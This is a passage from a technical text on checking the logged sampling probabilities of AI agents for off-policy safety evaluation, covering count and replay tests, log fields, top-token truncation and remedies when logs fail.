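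The tests are uninformative if the evaluator calculated the probabilities from the logged action counts. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) shows that action frequencies used as probabilities automatically pass the count test and give an average weight of 1 for every target policy. In the paper's simulation of two million records, a hidden user characteristic affected both the logged choice and its outcome. Weighting by these frequencies often led to choosing the worse of two policies, and neither test detected the problem.

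The agent that deleted temporary files with probability 0.18 and original documents with probability 0.02 is a similar case. A behaviour model that ignores the folder predicts 0.1 everywhere, and the log of 1,000 decisions contains the expected 100 deletions. The error appears only when the evaluator splits the log by folder and finds 10 deletions of originals instead of the expected 50. If nobody recorded the folder, no test on the log can detect the error.

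Fitting a temperature by maximum likelihood makes $D$ zero by construction, so the surprise test cannot show whether a temperature was the right explanation.

### Replay with a known seed

Li, Chen and colleagues also describe a more direct check. The system logs a random seed with each decision, and the evaluator later uses it to repeat the draw and see whether the recorded probabilities produce the logged action.

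Suppose the seed for one decision of the file-handling agent gives $u = 0.7$ and the log contains a read. With the recorded probabilities, read covers the range up to 0.6, so the sampler should have chosen write. This one record is enough to show that the log is inconsistent. The recorded probabilities give the wrong call whenever $u$ lies between 0.6 and 0.783 or between 0.9 and 0.978, which is 26% of the time, so checking ten records has a 95% chance of revealing the fault.

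Replay needs fewer records than counting because it removes the chance variation in the draws, but errors in the probabilities of rare actions are still hard to detect. If the log gives a harmful call a probability of 0.001 when the true value is 0.0005, about one record in 2,000 fails replay. Replay then needs about 3,200 records for an 80% chance of detecting the error, compared with 20,000 for the count test.

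If the log does not contain the distributions, the evaluator can recompute them with a trusted copy of the old model. Each decision should start from the logged history, since regenerating a whole trajectory would let one mismatch change everything after it. Small numerical differences also cause occasional mismatches when $u$ is close to a boundary. For a sampler that adds Gumbel noise $g_i$ to the scores, a useful measure is how far the logged token $a$ falls short of the winner:

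$$m = \max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right) - \left(\frac{z_a}{T} + g_a\right)$$

A shortfall of 0.01 may come from rounding, but a shortfall of 2 means that the scores, settings or noise differ from those used in the draw. On a server whose results don't depend on the batch, as in Xin and colleagues' system, rounding can't explain even a small shortfall.

Replay requires the model's weights, the sampler's code and its method for turning a seed into random numbers, so a customer of a closed service usually cannot use it. Replay also cannot detect records that never reached the log.

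### What the log should contain

The following record would allow all of these checks:

| Field | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Token ids of prompt and response for every call | Text that splits into different tokens later |
| Sampling probability of each drawn token, from the same forward pass | Denominators that ignore decoding settings or come from a different batch |
| Raw scores of the leading tokens and the drawn one | Unclear reporting conventions, wrong temperature |
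| All decoding settings, including defaults, and their order | Hidden defaults, truncation before or after temperature |
| Versions of the weights, number format, tokeniser and serving software | Unannounced changes to the model |
| Full context, including system prompt, tool descriptions and reasoning | Probabilities computed in a context the agent never had |
| Seed for each draw | Shared seeds, no possibility of replay |
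| Retries, rejected candidates, filters and approvals | An executed action with a different probability from the sampled text |
| An entry opened before the action runs, and the share of records kept | Records missing because of their outcome |

The sampling probability is the only field that goes directly into the denominator, if the agent executed what it sampled. The numerator requires the context and token ids, because the new agent has to score the same action after the same history. The other fields are for testing and repairing the probabilities. The *Fixed-Horizon* paper adds that the software should compute and log the probability after it applies any safety rules and before it makes the draw.

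The scores are the only part of the log that takes much storage. The ids and scores of the top 100 tokens take about 800 bytes per generated token, or 4 megabytes for a 5,000-token trajectory. Storing scores for the whole vocabulary would take far more.

Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, tested how often such a list contains the token the sampler picks. They stored the leading scores for every token that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote in response to 500 creative prompts, and added the drawn token whenever it was missing:

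| Temperature | Leading tokens stored | Positions | Drawn token not among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 144,774 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 143,841 | 0.09% |
| 1.5 | 200 | 149,222 | 88.4% |

At the rate for temperature 0.8, a 5,000-token trajectory contains four or five drawn tokens outside the top 100. The rate is probably lower for tool calls, which are more predictable than stories. An evaluator needs the probability of every drawn token, so a log should always include the drawn token, even when it falls outside the top 100.

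At temperature 1.5 the list is nearly useless. Parupudi and colleagues stored 200 tokens to keep at least 95% of the probability, so only about 5% of the drawn tokens should have fallen outside the list. A count test with "not stored" as the action suggests that the stored tokens held closer to 12% of the probability. Parupudi and colleagues rescaled the stored tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, which makes each one about eight times too large if the true total is 12%. The rescaling may do little harm in their own study, which ranks texts by creativity, but it would ruin an importance weight.

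The server can prevent this error by storing one more number per token, the sum of $e^{z_j/T}$ over the whole vocabulary. The evaluator can then compute the correct probability of every stored token before truncation and the total probability of the missing tokens. An evaluator who still has the old weights can also fill in the missing tokens' individual probabilities. Li, Zhou and Lan do this in training, where the sampler reports probabilities for only 128 tokens. They take the other tokens' probabilities from the training program and rescale them to sum to the sampler's remaining probability.

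### When a log fails

The pattern of errors may suggest a cause. If all improbable actions occur less often than their logged probabilities predict, the temperature is a likely cause. If one tool never appears, truncation or a filter may have removed it. Errors that begin on a certain date suggest a new model version. The evaluator can then correct the probabilities, ideally using settings from a configuration file, because settings fitted to the log will pass some of the tests even if they are wrong.

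If the cause is unknown, one option is to widen the interval using a bound on the error, as described earlier. The count test can supply this bound. With 22 deletions instead of the expected 100, the 95% interval for the ratio of actual to recorded probability runs from 0.14 to 0.33. Dividing the estimated failure rate of 0.043 by these ratios gives a range of 0.13 to 0.31, which includes the true rate of 0.2. This assumes the ratio is the same for harmful and harmless deletions, which was false in the example with two folders.

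The evaluator can also restrict the claim to a part of the log that passes the replay test, such as one model version or one period. The evaluator must not select individual records by whether they pass, because whether a record passes depends on the action. Dropping all mismatches from the faulty log would leave 74% of the records and an estimated failure rate of 0.059, still far below 0.2.

Sometimes the evaluator should make no claim about the failure rate. Landesberg and Narayan apply a similar rule to a different kind of error. For each new chat model, they compare an automated judge's calibrated scores with a small set of more reliable ratings. The average error was close to zero for three models but −0.31 for one instructed to be unhelpful, so they declined to report an absolute score for it. They might still have ranked it against the others, but a safety certificate requires the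 absolute failure rate.

The remaining option is to collect new runs. If the probabilities are sound and the interval is wide only because the log is small, more data from the same agent will narrow it. If the log does not cover what the new agent does, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* recommends changing how the system collects data. In its example, engineers at Microsoft's search engine Bing randomly varied a threshold for displaying ads prominently. They used data from 22 million result pages to predict the effect of lowering the threshold by 18%, and the prediction was accurate when compared with a separate measurement of that effect. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

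For an agent, the equivalent is to give every tool a minimum probability in a sandbox. Raising the probability of delete from 0.022 to 0.05 would lower its correct weight from 9.2 to 4. The minimum has to apply to the sampler. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest raising only the probability in the weight's denominator when a system cannot guarantee a minimum, but this leads to the same underestimate as Strehl and colleagues' floor.

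If a realistic sandbox is available, the evaluator can also run the new agent there and count its failures, which requires no logged probabilities. About 300 independent runs without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that sandbox is below 1%, and about 3,000 are enough for 0.1%.
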